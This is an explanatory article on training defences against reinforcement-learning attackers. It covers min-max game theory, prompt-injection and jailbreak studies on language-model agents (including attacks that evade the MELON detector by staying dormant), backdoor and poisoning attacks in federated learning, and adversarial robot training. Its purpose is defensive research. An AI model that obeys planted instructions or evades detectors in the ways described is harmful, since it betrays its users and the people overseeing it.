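# Training defences against reinforcement-learning attackers before deployment

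## Attackers, defenders and what counts as an unseen adversary

Developers can harden a computer system before outsiders attack it by training it against a reinforcement-learning attacker, a program that learns by trial and error how to make the system fail. They train the system on those failures until it resists. The system, called the defender, may be a language model that reads a user's email, a program that plays Go, or the rule a server uses to combine updates from thousands of phones. Developers hope that a defender that withstands strong learned attackers will also withstand unseen ones. Whether it does depends partly on what "unseen" means, and researchers use the word for some very different tests.

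### Learning from reward

A policy is a rule that determines a system's next action from what the system observes. A reward is a number that measures how well the system is doing. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximise the expected sum of rewards, according to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that in most of the algorithms, the learner repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings, acts, and then observes the new state and a reward.

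A learned attacker earns its reward when the defender fails. In *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker is a language model that writes a batch of candidate attacks on one goal. Each candidate scores 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if not. The algorithm then makes candidates that scored above the batch's average more probable next time. Nobody has to tell the attacker how to attack, but the reward doesn't favour finding a second method when the first one keeps working. Learned attackers often end up repeating a few tricks, a failure known as mode collapse.

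People who build language models use "pre-training" for the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous corpus. Pre-training a defence means training it against simulated attackers before deployment, as in the federated-learning defence that trains on simulated attacks first and keeps adapting once in use. For a language model, this second kind of pre-training can happen during "post-training", the stage that follows text prediction. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, trains its models against attackers at that stage, as *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) explains.

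### The defender's problem as a game

Adversarial training means training a system on attacks made against it. Write θ for the defender's adjustable parameters, φ for the attacker's, and L(θ, φ) for the loss the defender suffers when the two meet. The defender's problem is then

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\phi}\;L(\theta,\phi).$$

The inner step of the formula finds the attacker φ that does the most damage to a given defender θ. The outer step then chooses the θ for which that worst case is least damaging. The order matters because in deployment the attacker faces a finished defender and can take its time.

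Formulations of this kind have a long history in statistics and optimisation. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) applied one to image classifiers, which can be fooled by changes too small for a person to notice. Earlier work had trained networks on changes computed in a single step. Mądry and colleagues instead computed a stronger, many-step attack against the current network throughout training. Their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on small photographs under the strongest attacks they tried.

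A low worst-case loss guarantees resistance only to the attacks that the inner maximum covers. Mądry and colleagues allowed attacks to change each pixel by a small amount. A network with almost no loss over all such changes resists them by definition, but the guarantee does not extend to a rotated picture or a sticker on a road sign. An "unseen" attack may therefore be a new attack of a permitted kind, or one of a kind that the definition of the game left out. Min-max training aims only at the former.

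Putting a learned attacker into the formula also makes the search for the maximum loss less thorough. Mądry and colleagues searched for a separate worst change to every image. A learned attacker has to produce all its attacks from one set of parameters, and reinforcement learning may settle on parameters well short of the best. The loss the attacker causes is therefore a lower bound on the worst case, and a defender may look safe in training only because the attacker was weak.

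### Why not train on a list?

Training on a collection of known attacks would be easier, but the resulting defence can fail against new ones. One defence, Meta-SecAlign, trained a language model on examples of hostile instructions hidden in the text it reads, and its developers reported that only 2% of the fixed attacks in a standard benchmark succeeded. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) searched for attacks against that particular model, and 96% succeeded. Their explanation is that models overfit to the public collections, which are small, and that real attackers need not use similar attacks.

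This is good evidence against lists but weaker evidence for learned attackers, because the study's reinforcement-learning attack also got past Data Sentinel in every case. Data Sentinel, another of the twelve defences in the study, is a detector fine-tuned with a min-max objective.

The case for trained attackers rests mostly on how many attacks they can produce. Wallace and colleagues point out that each new ability of a language model opens new places to attack, faster than people can write examples. He and colleagues add that a single trained attacker reuses what it learns from exploration across many tasks and can produce thousands of working attacks, whereas the best search methods may need hundreds of trial runs for each task. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) found that training also improved an attacker's performance on goals it had not been trained on.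 Unlike a fixed list of attacks, a trained attacker can also keep adapting. Once the defender blocks a method, that method stops earning reward, and the attacker's training shifts towards whatever still works.

### Two doors

A small example shows why the choice of opponent matters. A defender can guard one of two doors, and an attacker picks one to try. The defender loses nothing if the attacker picks the guarded door, but otherwise loses 3 points at door 1 or 1 point at door 2.

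| Defender's loss | Attack on door 1 | Attack on door 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guard door 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Guard door 2 | 3 | 0 |

Suppose the training attacker always picks door 1. The defender learns to guard door 1 every time, and its loss falls to zero. A new attacker that picks door 2 then causes a loss of 1 every time. More training against the original attacker would not help, because the defender already loses nothing to it.

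Now let the defender guard door 1 with probability *p*. The expected loss is 3(1 − *p*) from an attack on door 1 and *p* from an attack on door 2. Raising *p* lowers the first and raises the second, so the worst-case expected loss is smallest when the two are equal. Solving 3(1 − *p*) = *p* gives *p* = 0.75 and an expected loss of 0.75 against any attacker. An attacker who tries door 1 a quarter of the time also guarantees an expected loss of 0.75, whatever the defender does. The minimax theorem ensures that the two sides' best guarantees are equal in any finite two-player game where one side's loss is the other's gain, provided both sides may randomise. If the defender cannot randomise, the lowest loss it can guarantee is 1.

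The robust defender loses an average of 0.75 per attack against the original attacker, while the specialist loses nothing. A perfect score against the training attacker can mean that a defender has specialised too far.

This game is small enough to write out in a table and solve with algebra. Larger games need repeated play, with reinforcement learning in place of algebra. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) explains why reinforcement learning can fill this role. While the opponent stays fixed, it is part of the learner's environment, so an ordinary reinforcement learner can look for the best response, the strategy that does best against that opponent.

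In the simplest scheme, the two sides take turns training against each other. The attacker is at door 1, so the defender guards door 1. The attacker then moves to door 2, the defender follows, and the attacker goes back to door 1. This cycle repeats forever. Each new defender beats the attacker it has just trained against but is no closer to 0.75 than the previous defender.

The cycle breaks if each side chooses the best response to everything the other has done so far, a procedure called fictitious play. If both sides start at door 1 and stay put when their options tie, the defender guards door 1 for five rounds, then switches after the attacker has tried door 2 four times. The share of rounds the defender has spent at door 1 drops to 0.56 by round 9 and climbs to 0.91 by round 45. It then swings less widely, reaching 0.69 at round 59, 0.85 at round 117, 0.71 at round 139 and 0.83 at round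 229. Robinson (1951) proved in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* that average play under this procedure always approaches the value of the game, here a loss of 0.75. Only one mixture achieves that value for the defender, so its share of rounds at door 1 must also approach 0.75.

Only the defender's average strategy over all rounds converges to equilibrium. In any single round the defender still guards one door, and an attacker who knew which one would use the other. If a developer deploys only the last version of a defender, rather than a mixture of all the versions, Robinson's theorem does not apply.

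Convergence can also be extremely slow. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, proved that for every whole number *k* ≥ 2 there is a game in which the distance from equilibrium after *t* rounds shrinks only in proportion to *t*^(−1/*k*). Their game for *k* = 8 has 76 actions per player, and halving the distance takes about 256 times as many rounds. We can infer little from the theorem about typical games, because these games were constructed to be hard. But 76 actions is very few compared with the number of messages an attacker could write to a language model.

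Training schemes for real systems differ in much the same way as these two procedures. Lanctot and colleagues describe each scheme by the weight it puts on different opponents. Alternating best responses put all the weight on the opponent's latest finished version, and fictitious play spreads it equally over all past versions. In self-play, both sides train at the same time, so all the weight falls on the opponent's current version. Lanctot and colleagues found that policies trained this way can overfit to each other's behaviour. Population training sets the defender against many different opponents, in an attempt to get the benefit of a long history without waiting for one to build up.

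None of these schemes helps with a door that is missing from the table. Suppose the building has a third entrance, and the defender loses 2 every time an attacker uses it. Dividing its time perfectly between doors 1 and 2 does not reduce that loss.

### Attacks on language models, and how to count them

Jailbreaks and prompt injections are two common kinds of attack on language models. In a jailbreak, the user tries to persuade the model to give help that its developer has forbidden, such as instructions for making a weapon. In a prompt injection, a third party plants text in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email, to hijack an agent (a model that can take actions with software tools) while it works for an innocent user. Wallace and colleagues call this "indirect" prompt injection, and also count "direct" injections, in which the user writes a message to override the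 developer's instructions.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections call for different defences. As He and colleagues observe, refusing is enough to defend against a jailbreak, because the request itself is harmful. An agent that stops work when it sees a prompt injection blocks the attack but fails its user, who wanted the email summarised. It has to ignore the planted instruction and still use the text around it. A study of any defence should therefore report benign utility, which is how well the defender does its ordinary work when nobody is attacking, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise count as perfectly robust.

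The usual measure of robustness is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker reaches its goal. Interpreting this rate requires knowing how successes are counted. He and colleagues count the fraction of attacked runs in which the agent carries out the planted task. In one experiment, Wallace and colleagues count a test case as lost if at least one of the attacker's attempts succeeds. If each attempt against the same defender has an independent 5% chance of success, the attack success rate is 5% with one attempt per case and 64% with twenty attempts under the at-least-one rule.

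### A ladder of tests

It helps to test a trained defender in stages, starting with the attacker it trained against and ending with an attacker trained to beat it. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested defences in a similar way, starting with existing attacks and, where those failed, ending with an attacker that knew about the defence and had ten rounds to revise its attack. One defence, which rewrites incoming text to remove planted instructions, failed against a noticeable share of attacks only at that last stage.

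The least demanding test of a defender is against the attacker used in training. A defender that still loses to that attacker has not learned what its training was meant to teach. If it wins, it may have learned something general, or it may have learned only to counter that attacker's habits.

The next kind of test uses held-out attacks, which the developer kept out of training but which nobody made in response to the finished defender. A defender that stops them has done more than memorise its training attacks, but how much more depends on how different the held-out attacks are. If every attack in a collection targets door 1, the tenth that the developer sets aside will target it too. Attacks that come from another source or have other goals are a better test. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) includes a version in which the attacker reuses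 web pages optimised against a different agent. Even those pages were not made to beat the defender under test, as a real attacker's would be.

The literature calls the next, stronger kind of attacker "adaptive", a word with two meanings that He and colleagues separate. An *iterative-adaptive* attacker queries the defender repeatedly and revises the attack after each answer. A *defence-adaptive* attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack around it. An attacker can be both, and this combination raised the success rate against a defence called MELON. MELON runs an agent a second time with the user's request swapped for a neutral one, and reports an attack if the same actions appear in both runs. Nasr and colleagues reached a 76% attack success rate against it by repeated search, without using knowledge of the mechanism. When they gave the search a full description of the mechanism,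 it found attacks that stayed dormant in the second run, and the rate rose to 95%.

When a defence survives an iterative-adaptive attacker, this shows that attacks are hard to find within a certain number of queries, so that number has to be stated. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* allows up to ten rounds, while the searches that He and colleagues run can take hundreds of trials per task. The result also depends on who or what is searching. Nasr and colleagues gave a subset of cases to both an automated search and human contestants. The search succeeded in 69% of these cases, and the humans collectively succeeded in all of them.

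The top rung is a fresh adversary, a new attacker trained against the finished, frozen defender, either from scratch or from an earlier attacker. An iterative-adaptive attacker can start over with each case, whereas a fresh adversary stores what it learns about the defender in its parameters and applies it to cases it has not tried. Some attackers blur this distinction by running reinforcement learning on the very case they are attacking. A fresh adversary is the closest practical approximation to the inner maximum in the formula. It would find door 2 almost at once against the defender who always guards door 1, but it would get no more than 0.75 against the one who guards door 1 three-quarters of the time, however long it trained.

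If a newly trained adversary wins, the defender has a weakness that others can find too. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found such weaknesses in Go programs that had learned to beat every earlier attack. If the adversary fails, the defender may be strong, but the adversary's training budget may also have been too small or its training run may have got stuck. Tseng and colleagues therefore measure robustness partly by how much computation it takes to train a winning adversary, compared with the amount used for the defence.

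## Federated learning: a defence trained on simulated attackers, then adapted online

Federated learning lets many devices train one model together without sending their data to a central server. Phones could use it to improve a shared keyboard, for instance, while each owner's messages stay on the phone. In every round the server picks some of the devices, known as clients, and sends them the current model. Each client trains the model a little further on its own data and sends back the change. The server then combines the changes:

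$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\mathrm{Aggr}(g_1,\dots,g_k).$$

Here $w_t$ is the model's weights in round $t$, $g_i$ is the update from client $i$, $\eta$ is a step size, and Aggr is the server's aggregation rule. The simplest rule, FedAvg, averages the updates.

The server never sees the data behind an update, so a malicious client can send anything. It may try to make the model's errors as large as possible, which is called untargeted poisoning. Or it may plant a backdoor, so that the model works normally on ordinary inputs but gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever the input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of a photograph.

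Servers already have defences against both. They can cap the size of each update, or discard the highest and lowest values for each weight before averaging (the "trimmed mean"). Once training ends, they can clip or prune neurons that seem to carry a backdoor. But somebody has to choose the settings, and stricter settings can make the model less accurate. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Stackelberg Game*, tried several caps against a backdoor attack. With a loose cap, the backdoor worked on 99.9% of images containing the trigger, and the model classified 63% of ordinary images correctly. A tight cap reduced these figures to 44% and 36%.

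Their alternative is a defender that learns to choose the settings in each round. It pre-trains against learned attackers in a simulator, then keeps learning for a while after the real clients connect.

### A game against a hidden type of attacker

Li and colleagues treat the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader (the server) commits to a strategy and a follower (the attacker) responds to it. The attacker's type, written ξ, covers its goal, its method and details such as the trigger it uses. The server doesn't know which type it faces and has only a list of possible types and a probability distribution $Q$ over them.

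The state of the game is the current model. In each round, the attacker chooses the updates that its clients send, and the defender chooses an aggregation rule and a clean-up to apply after training. The defender's reward is the negative of the model's loss after the clean-up. The server actually performs the clean-up only when training ends or a client leaves, but the defender earns a reward in every round because clients may leave at any time and take the current model with them.

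The usual solution to such a game is a Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the defender picks the one policy with the highest average reward over the attacker types, assuming each type makes its best response. The defender then keeps that policy, even as the attacker's behaviour gradually reveals its type. *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier workshop paper on the same defence, considered having the defender infer the type by Bayes' rule. That calculation is intractable when the state is a whole neural network, so the defender instead adjusts its policy in whatever direction seems to raise its reward, without trying to identify the type.

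A toy example shows the benefit of adapting. Suppose the defender has a single setting, whose best value is 1 against one type of attacker and 3 against another, and the loss is the squared distance from the best value. If the types are equally likely, the best fixed setting is 2, which gives a loss of 1 against either. If the defender instead starts at 2 and makes three adjustments, each covering half the remaining distance to the best value, its loss drops to 1/64 against either type. Meta-learning aims to find a starting point from which a few adjustments are enough.

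In the full game, write $J_D(\theta,\phi,\xi)$ for the defender's expected total reward when it has parameters θ and meets an attacker of type ξ with parameters φ, and $J_A$ for the attacker's. After watching a stretch of play τ, the defender estimates how to improve and takes a step of size η:

$$\theta'(\tau) = \theta + \eta\,\hat\nabla_\theta J_D(\tau).$$

A *meta-Stackelberg equilibrium* is a solution to

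$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim Q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[J_D(\theta'(\tau),\phi^*_\xi,\xi)\big]
\quad\text{where}\quad
\phi^*_\xi\in\arg\max_{\phi}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\,J_A(\theta'(\tau),\phi,\xi)\ \text{ for every }\xi.$$

The defender picks the starting point that will work best once the defender has adapted, assuming that every type of attacker plays its best response to the adapted defender.

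This problem is less demanding for the defender than the min-max problem of the previous section. Each type of attacker does as much damage as it can, but the defender only has to do well on average over the types. At equilibrium, it can still do badly against a type to which $Q$ gives little weight.

### The simulator and its attackers

To pre-train, the server must simulate its clients without access to their data. Li and colleagues assume that it holds a small sample, which they call root data, consisting of 100 images for MNIST (handwritten digits) and 200 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). The server makes altered copies of these images, trains an image generator on them, and uses the generator's output to imitate the clients' local training. The simulated system has 10 clients, compared with 100 in the real one.

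The generated images are poor. A classifier trained directly on them averaged 57% accuracy on the digits and 38% on the photographs, compared with 90% and 71% for ordinary federated training with no attacker. But the images only need to be good enough to train the server's defence in simulation.

The server also needs assumptions about the attackers. If the number of malicious clients is unknown, the server assumes something near the worst plausible number. If the trigger is unknown, a second generator produces triggers designed to do as much harm as possible. The server uses learned attackers as stand-ins for attack methods it has not encountered.

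Li and colleagues give three reasons for this last choice. Learned attackers plan over many rounds, whereas most published attacks maximise damage in the current round. Learned attackers act by choosing model updates, the most general action available, so in principle they can imitate any other attack with the same goal. They can also combine existing attacks by tuning the mixture.

The second reason rests on a sound argument. If an attacker has found its best response to a defender, no other attack it could have chosen would serve its goal better, so a defender that is robust to this attacker is also robust to those other attacks. But the argument covers only attacks the attacker could have chosen, and in the experiments its options were narrow. To keep the search manageable, Li and colleagues reduced the attacker's action to three numbers and made all the malicious clients under one attacker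 behave identically, which excludes attacks in which those clients play different roles.

The defender is also compressed. Its input is only the last two hidden layers of the model, and its output in each round is three numbers: the cap on the size of updates, the share of extreme values to trim, and the strength of the post-training clean-up. Learning can therefore find better settings for known defences and change them as training goes on, but it can't produce a new defence, so more pre-training won't stop an attack that gets past every setting.

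### Two loops, then the real clients

Pre-training produces a *meta-policy*, the starting point from which the defender will later adapt. It begins with learned attackers that have already trained against existing defences. Each of its 100 iterations draws ten attacks from the list and does the following for each one:

1. It copies the meta-policy and adapts the copy to the attacker's current version.
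2. It freezes the adapted copy and trains the attacker against it. This is the inner loop.
3. It works out how the adapted copy should change to do better against the improved attacker.

The outer loop then moves the meta-policy by the average of those changes. In the experiments, the attacker and the defender each take ten training steps per sampled attack.

An exact version of the third step would also account for how a change in the starting point alters the adaptation that follows. This requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation to estimate in reinforcement learning. The experiments instead use an approach based on Reptile, a meta-learning algorithm that Nichol, Achiam and Schulman published in 2018. Reptile ignores the second derivatives and moves the starting point towards the point that adaptation reached. This introduces a bias but takes much less computation. In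 the toy example, Reptile would pull the starting point towards 1 and towards 3 equally often, so the starting point would settle near 2.

This training scheme resembles alternating best responses more than fictitious play, because the defender trains against only the latest version of each learned attacker. Any variety among the attackers comes from including several types.

When the real clients connect, the defender starts from the meta-policy and keeps learning for the first 50 of 500 rounds on MNIST, or the first 100 of 1,000 on CIFAR-10. It has time to learn because a server may wait up to ten minutes for its clients to respond. It can't measure its true reward without the clients' data, so it estimates the reward from its generated images. It can improve the estimate by reconstructing clients' images from the updates they send, and by searching the model for hidden triggers.

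The reconstruction threatens the privacy that federated learning is used to protect. Researchers developed the technique to show how easily federated learning leaks private data. Li and colleagues blur the recovered images and mix them with generated ones, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

### The theorems and what they assume

Li and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium, to within a tolerance ε, in $O(\varepsilon^{-2})$ iterations, each using $O(\varepsilon^{-4})$ samples. Halving the tolerance therefore takes about 4 times as many iterations and 16 times as many samples in each, or 64 times as many samples in total. The inner loop adds a little more, because the number of attacker steps grows with the logarithm of 1/ε.

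The equilibrium in the theorem is weaker than the one defined above, which Pan and colleagues explain may not exist, even in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. The theorem guarantees a *first-order* equilibrium, where neither side can gain much by changing its parameters slightly. The defender's policy at such a point might be excellent, or it might be one that larger changes would improve. The proof shows that some iteration reaches such a point, but not that the last one does, and the algorithm returns the last one. The proof also covers only the version with second derivatives, while Li and colleagues tested the Reptile version, which needs less computation.

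One of the two most important assumptions is a Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which implies that an attacker who can't improve by small changes has already found its best attack. This rules out the main worry about learned attackers, that they get stuck on a weaker attack and make the defender look safer than it is. Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has justified the condition theoretically for this kind of problem, though they point to an experiment in which it seemed to hold.

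The condition also seems to be misstated. As printed, it applies to the defender's reward as well, with a maximum over the attacker's parameters. Combined with the next assumption, this would make the attacker's best choice also its worst, so its choice could have no effect. The maximum should presumably be a minimum, in which case the standard proof for problems of this kind should work.

The other assumption is strict competition, which means the two rewards satisfy $r_D = c\,r_A + d$ for some negative constant $c$, so whatever helps one side hurts the other in proportion. This fits untargeted poisoning, where the attacker wants to cause exactly the loss that the defender wants to avoid, but it fits backdoors badly because both sides want the model to work on ordinary images. When Li and colleagues ran one backdoor attack against undefended FedAvg, it succeeded on every image with the trigger,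 while accuracy on ordinary images was 71.4%, slightly above the 70.8% without an attack. Pan and colleagues had asserted that backdoors are strictly competitive too, but gave no argument, and the 2024 paper makes the claim only for untargeted attacks.

A separate result, Proposition 1, deals with attacks that the defender has never met. Let $\hat V(\theta)$ be the defender's average reward, after adaptation, against $m$ training attacks, and $\hat V_{m+1}(\theta)$ its reward against a new one. Then

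$$\big|\hat V_{m+1}(\theta)-\hat V(\theta)\big|\;\le\;2\eta G^2\,\bar\delta\;+\;\big(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{H-1}\big)\,\delta_{\text{mix}}.$$

Here $\bar\delta$ is the new attack's average distance from the training attacks, and $\delta_{\text{mix}}$ is its distance from an even mixture of them. Both are total variation distances between the distributions of play histories that the attacks produce, leaving out the defender's own choices. They range from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap. $G$ limits how steeply rewards can change, $γ$ is the discount on future rewards and $H$ is the number of rounds. So a defender that does well in training also does well against a new attack if it resembles the training attacks.

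The bound is true but probably too loose to be very useful. The distances are between whole histories, so small differences add up over hundreds of rounds. Suppose that in each round the new attack has a 1% chance of doing something that no training attack ever would. Over 200 rounds, the length of the MNIST simulations, it does so at least once with probability 0.87, so the distance is at least 0.87. With a discount of 0.99, the second distance is multiplied by about 87, which is also the maximum reward a defender can get in the proof. The second term alone then allows a gap of 75 out of 87.

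The proposition also holds the attack policies fixed, so it does not cover an attacker that studies the defender and changes its behaviour, which is the case that matters most for security. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a universal defence would need an extensive set of training attacks and a long pre-training, and they limit their experiments to a subset of the possible unknowns.

### Results against fixed and learned attackers

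Li and colleagues ran all the tests of their defence themselves. Two of them, Henger Li and Zizhan Zheng, had also helped to develop the learned attackers, so one research group supplied the defence, the attackers it trained on and the strongest attackers it faced. They compared three versions of the defender:

- *Meta-RL* pre-trains only against fixed attacks.
- *Meta-SG* pre-trains against learned attackers.
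- *Meta-SG+* pre-trains against both.

Their most detailed table of results covers meta-RL, the version trained without a learned attacker. The next table gives part of it, for CIFAR-10 after 500 rounds. Each cell gives average accuracy on ordinary images, then the share of images with the trigger that the model puts in the attacker's chosen class, which serves as the success rate for backdoor attacks. With ten classes, an unattacked model scores about 10% on the second measure by chance. IPM and LMP are untargeted poisoning attacks. BFL and DBA are backdoor attacks, and DBA splits its trigger among several clients. The middle column combines two existing defences, which Li and colleagues tuned by hand.

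| Attack | FedAvg (no defence) | FLTrust + NeuroClip | Meta-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 / 10.0 | 71.0 / 10.6 | 70.5 / 10.0 |
| IPM | 13.7 / 3.1 | 66.6 / 9.7 | 68.6 / 6.4 |
| LMP | 11.2 / 11.7 | 70.8 / 10.4 | 71.1 / 3.7 |
| BFL | 71.4 / 100 | 71.0 / 10.6 | 71.1 / 1.4 |
| DBA | 70.1 / 78.2 | 66.2 / 99.5 | 67.0 / 28.4 |
| IPM + BFL | 31.0 / 82.2 | 68.2 / 2.7 | 69.5 / 0.3 |
| LMP + DBA | 11.2 / 18.2 | 60.3 / 84.2 | 69.3 / 21.4 |

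Meta-RL barely reduces the model's performance when there is no attack. It defends against DBA far better than the hand-tuned combination does, and the two otherwise perform similarly. However, meta-RL was trained on all four individual attacks, so only the mixtures were new, and DBA still succeeded on more than a quarter of the images. The table is good evidence that reinforcement learning can tune several defences at once, but it provides no evidence about unseen attackers.

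The case for training on learned attackers rests on a comparison between meta-RL, which trains on fixed attacks, and meta-SG, which trains on learned ones. When Li and colleagues tested both against a learned poisoning attacker, meta-RL recovered slowly on MNIST and failed to adapt on CIFAR-10, while meta-SG adapted quickly on both. Training on fixed attacks evidently didn't prepare the defender for a learned one. *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning (Technical Report)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier account of these experiments, reports that meta-SG's accuracy under this attack was about 90% on MNIST and 70% on CIFAR-10.

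Training on learned attackers carried over to fixed ones, with a small loss in performance. Meta-SG, which had never trained on LMP, did only slightly worse against it than meta-SG+, which had. Li, Xu and colleagues found a similar gap between meta-SG and meta-RL, of less than 5% by the time the model had nearly converged. This result best supports the hope behind pre-training. However, the held-out attacks, LMP and IPM, are both simpler than the attackers meta-SG trained against and share their goal.

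Meta-SG's results against backdoor attacks are more mixed. On MNIST, a learned backdoor attacker succeeded on 99% of images with the trigger against Krum, a well-known aggregation rule, and on 90% against CRFL, which clips the shared model's weights and adds noise to them. It succeeded on 21% against meta-SG. Meta-SG was also tested on two attacks that were not used in its training, BFL and DBA. BFL's success rate was below 1% against meta-SG, compared with 43% against CRFL. But meta-SG did no better than CRFL against DBA, which succeeded 22.6% of the time against meta-SG and 21.5% against CRFL.

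Performance also depends on how much the server knows about the backdoor. If the server knows both the trigger and the target class, and can pre-train on the clients' real data, meta-SG removes the backdoor almost entirely. If it doesn't know the target class, meta-SG is unstable because the defender sometimes protects the wrong class. If it doesn't know the trigger, simulating worst-case triggers is meant to compensate but only partly does, and the backdoor still works on nearly half the images at the end of training. Reconstructing clients' images and searching for the trigger during adaptation helps considerably, but raises the privacy problem already described.

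Li and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks that meta-SG had not met in pre-training. They measured average accuracy on MNIST after 250 rounds:

| Attack on meta-SG | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Learned attacker with three action dimensions (the training attacker) | 86.5% |
| Adaptive LMP | 86.9% |
| Learned attacker with one action dimension | 87.2% |

The one-dimensional attacker is a restricted form of the training attacker that can adjust only a scaling factor, so one would expect it to do less harm. This makes it less surprising that meta-SG did even better against the unseen attacks, a result Li and colleagues call interesting. Adaptive LMP is a fairer test, since it uses the honest clients' updates in every round. But the table has no figures for other defences, so we can't tell from it how dangerous either attack is. The differences are also under one percentage point, and Li and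 colleagues fixed the random seeds and report no spread across repeated runs.

### Pre-training without adaptation, and the reverse

Li and colleagues removed each stage of the defence in turn and measured average accuracy under IPM, one of the simpler attacks. This experiment bears directly on whether pre-training produces a robust defender.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 90.2% | 70.8% |
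| Under IPM, pre-training only | 61.3% | 12.8% |
| Under IPM, adaptation only | 41.3% | 37.6% |

Neither stage is enough. With both, meta-SG averaged 89.5% on MNIST under the same attack, and meta-RL averaged 68.6% on CIFAR-10.

The CIFAR-10 figure for pre-training alone is surprisingly low. Random guessing would give 10% accuracy, and FedAvg with no defence reached 13.7% under IPM. A trimmed mean with a fixed setting reached 65.4%. Since the pre-trained defender controls a trimmed mean as one of its tools, it must have been choosing bad settings. Li and colleagues attribute the result to differences between the simulated and real environments, which is plausible given the generated images and the ten simulated clients. They don't specify which version of the defender they used. If it was meta-RL, it failed against an attack from its own training set.

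In this case, the pre-trained defence did not work on the real system without further learning, let alone against an unfamiliar attacker. Pre-training gave it a good starting point for that learning, which is valuable because adaptation from a random start also failed, but this is a more modest benefit than robustness. The defence therefore has to learn during an attack, from rewards it can only estimate.

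The quality of the simulator matters too. In another MNIST test, again under IPM, Li and colleagues cut the root data from 100 images to 60, and meta-SG's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 85.5%. With 20 images, two of the ten digits were missing from the sample, and accuracy fell to 69.0%. Biased samples also lowered accuracy. When zeros made up 70% of the root images, one of the other digits was missing, and accuracy was 75.7%.

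### Who moves last

A fresh adversary, as defined in the previous section, trains against the finished defender. Li and colleagues came close to this test. They state that in several of their experiments the learned attacker trained before the first real round, against the meta-policy it was about to face. This is a much better test than reusing an old attacker.

But the defender adapts the meta-policy once the real rounds begin, so the attacker has a strategy for beating a policy that the server no longer uses. The attacker can still react to the current model, but none of the reported experiments includes one that trained against the defence as it adapts. A real attacker who knew about the adaptation could plan for it. Pre-training was stricter than the test in this respect, because the simulated attackers did train against adapted defenders.

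The defender stops learning after 50 or 100 rounds, so an attacker could imitate one type until then and switch to another. In the toy example, a defender that has adapted to the first type is at 1.125. If the attacker then switches to the second type, the defender loses about 3.5, while one that had stayed at 2 would lose only 1. The real defender might do better, since its policy still responds to the state of the model after learning stops, and a server could also let it keep learning. Li and colleagues report no test of a switching attacker.

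*Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025), a paper on another reinforcement-learning defence, describes two later attacks that also exploit time. In PoisonedFL, malicious clients keep their updates consistent over many rounds and so persistently evade leading defences. In the other attack, malicious clients disconnect and rejoin with a new strategy. Li and colleagues tried neither attack, and the second closely resembles the switch in the toy example.

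## Simulated robots: from one trained adversary to many

Robotics researchers were training policies against learned adversaries years before Li and colleagues brought the idea to federated learning. At first they wanted policies that would still work in the real world, which simulators never match exactly. A policy that walks well in simulation may fall on a floor with less grip, or when the real robot is slightly heavier than the simulated one. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) borrowed an idea from control theory and treated errors in the model as extra forces on the robot. Unexpectedly high friction, for example, acts like a force at the foot that opposes its motion. A robot that can withstand any disturbing force should also cope with an inaccurate model.

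### An adversary that pushes

Nobody can train a robot on every possible force, so Pinto and colleagues trained a second policy to find the harmful ones. The defender controls the robot's joints and earns the task's usual reward. The adversary observes the same state, applies forces at a few chosen points on the robot's body, and receives the negative of the defender's reward. Their method, known as RARL, alternates between two phases:

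1. Hold the adversary fixed and train the defender against it for a set number of updates.
2. Hold the defender fixed and train the adversary against it for a set number of updates.

This resembles the alternating best responses described earlier, except that each side trains for a set number of updates, whether or not it reaches a best response.

Pinto and colleagues tried RARL on five simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator: a pole balanced on a cart, a swimmer, a one-legged hopper, and two two-dimensional robots with two legs, HalfCheetah and Walker2D. The adversary could push the hopper only on its foot, but it could push HalfCheetah on the torso and both feet. Pinto and colleagues had to choose the adversary's maximum force carefully, because an adversary that is too strong can always stop the robot from doing its task, and the defender then learns very little.

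Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (RARL) trained 50 policies against an adversary for each task, from different random starting points, and compared them with policies trained by the same algorithm without an adversary. It then tested the policies with different torso masses and contact friction. When friction changed, the ordinary policies lost much of their reward and the RARL policies lost less. The RARL policies also did better under most combinations of mass and friction. In ordinary conditions, training against an adversary reduced reward little or not at all. The best RARL policy scored 5,444 on HalfCheetah, compared with 5,093 for the best ordinary one, and the two were nearly equal on Hopper.

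A heavier torso is new to the defender, but unlike an opponent, it isn't chosen to make the robot fall and doesn't react to what the robot does. A policy could therefore cope with every plausible weight and still be knocked over by a well-timed push.

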